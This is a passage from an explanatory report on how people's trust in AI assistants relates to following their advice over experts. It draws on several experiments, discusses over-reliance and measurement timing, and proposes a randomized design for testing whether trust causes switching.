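To find out what agreeableness does, researchers could use a full questionnaire that scores trust separately from the rest of the trait, and randomly assign who speaks last. Agreeable people should side with the experts in either order if they are loyal to experts, but keep whichever position they adopted first if they dislike changing their minds. For an 80% chance of detecting a total effect as small as the one calculated above, researchers would need about 900 initial approvers, three times as many as in Harborview.

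### Trust before and after the decision

Competent trust had the largest coefficient in the flood-budget model. This is consistent with the common-sense view that people follow advisers they believe to be honest, and with the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues described earlier, where people with more trust in the situation relied on the AI more. But participants rated the assistant only after deciding, so we can't tell from this result whether trust led them to reject the budget.

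People seem to think better of an AI after following it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who relied more on the AI's advice were more confident afterwards in the AI and in themselves, even though those who used its advice often failed to check it and missed important information. Some of the link between trust and switching in Harborview may likewise have arisen because switching raised people's trust in the AI.

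The flood-budget researchers expected that making the assistant warmer or tailoring it to people's backgrounds would increase trust in it, and that the added trust would make it more persuasive. Neither change had a significant effect on trust. Average competent trust ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 out of 7 across the four versions, and was highest for the version with neither. The differences in trust that predicted decisions were therefore ones that people brought with them or developed during the conversation, and people who differ in trust may differ in other ways too.

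The two kinds of trust had opposite links to confidence in the experts. Each extra point of competent trust went with a fall in confidence that was 3.5 points larger, and each extra point of emotional trust with one that was 2.9 points smaller. For someone a point higher on both, the effects nearly cancel:

3.48 − 2.94 = 0.54 points

The assistant was therefore most persuasive among people who thought it honest but did not feel especially comfortable relying on it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people with the opposite combination, more comfort than belief in its honesty, saw the assistant as warm but incompetent. This interpretation is speculative. The two kinds of trust were closely correlated (about 0.77), so relatively few participants had much more of one than the other, and the estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on those few.

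General trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor in the fact-checking experiment. For someone with a 35% chance of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer, one standard deviation more trust implies a chance of about 52%. Trusting participants also agreed more with its right answers, so trust made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They sent the chatbot more messages and were less likely to consult other sources. The researchers measured this trust after the task too, although they asked about chatbots in general.

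In the Python experiment, students who trusted the assistant more relied on it less appropriately (a correlation of −0.42). This partly reflects how often the assistant was wrong. Students rejected only about 2% of its correct recommendations, so more trust could hardly help there, and students differed mainly in how many wrong recommendations they accepted. A student who followed every recommendation would have relied appropriately on 8 of the 14 problems, or 57%, compared with the actual average of 62%. With an assistant that was almost always right, the same trusting students would have scored well. Students also rated their trust at the end, so those who had noticed the assistant's errors had good reason to report less trust.

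Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, got the order right by measuring trust before each decision. For each of 30 problems, participants made a decision, saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before the next problem. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and a group of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

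People's trust in the AI changed from one problem to the next, and their decisions changed with it. Across the three groups, the correlation between the latest trust rating and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

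Those correlations are much higher than they would be for individual decisions. The researchers grouped all the decisions made at each trust level and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between people and problems. Pooling the decisions also doesn't separate whether a person switches more when her own trust rises or whether people who always trust the AI also always switch. The data still suggest that trust is partly a response to recent experience, and that a single rating at the end of a study misses much of that response.

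This may explain why personality is a weak predictor. Srinivasan and Thomason note that in earlier work, people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. They had more success responding to people's trust in the AI at the moment of decision. When trust was high, showing people reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. Showing such reasons all the time helped less.

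None of these experiments varied trust at random, so they can't show that trust makes people abandon experts. To test this, researchers could randomly assign participants to read a record of either balanced or slanted advice the assistant had given on other projects. They would measure trust immediately, let both groups have the same conversation about the flood budget, and compare the switch rates. If the records changed trust but not the switch rates, the link between trust and switching in Harborview probably arose because people rated the assistant more highly after taking its side.
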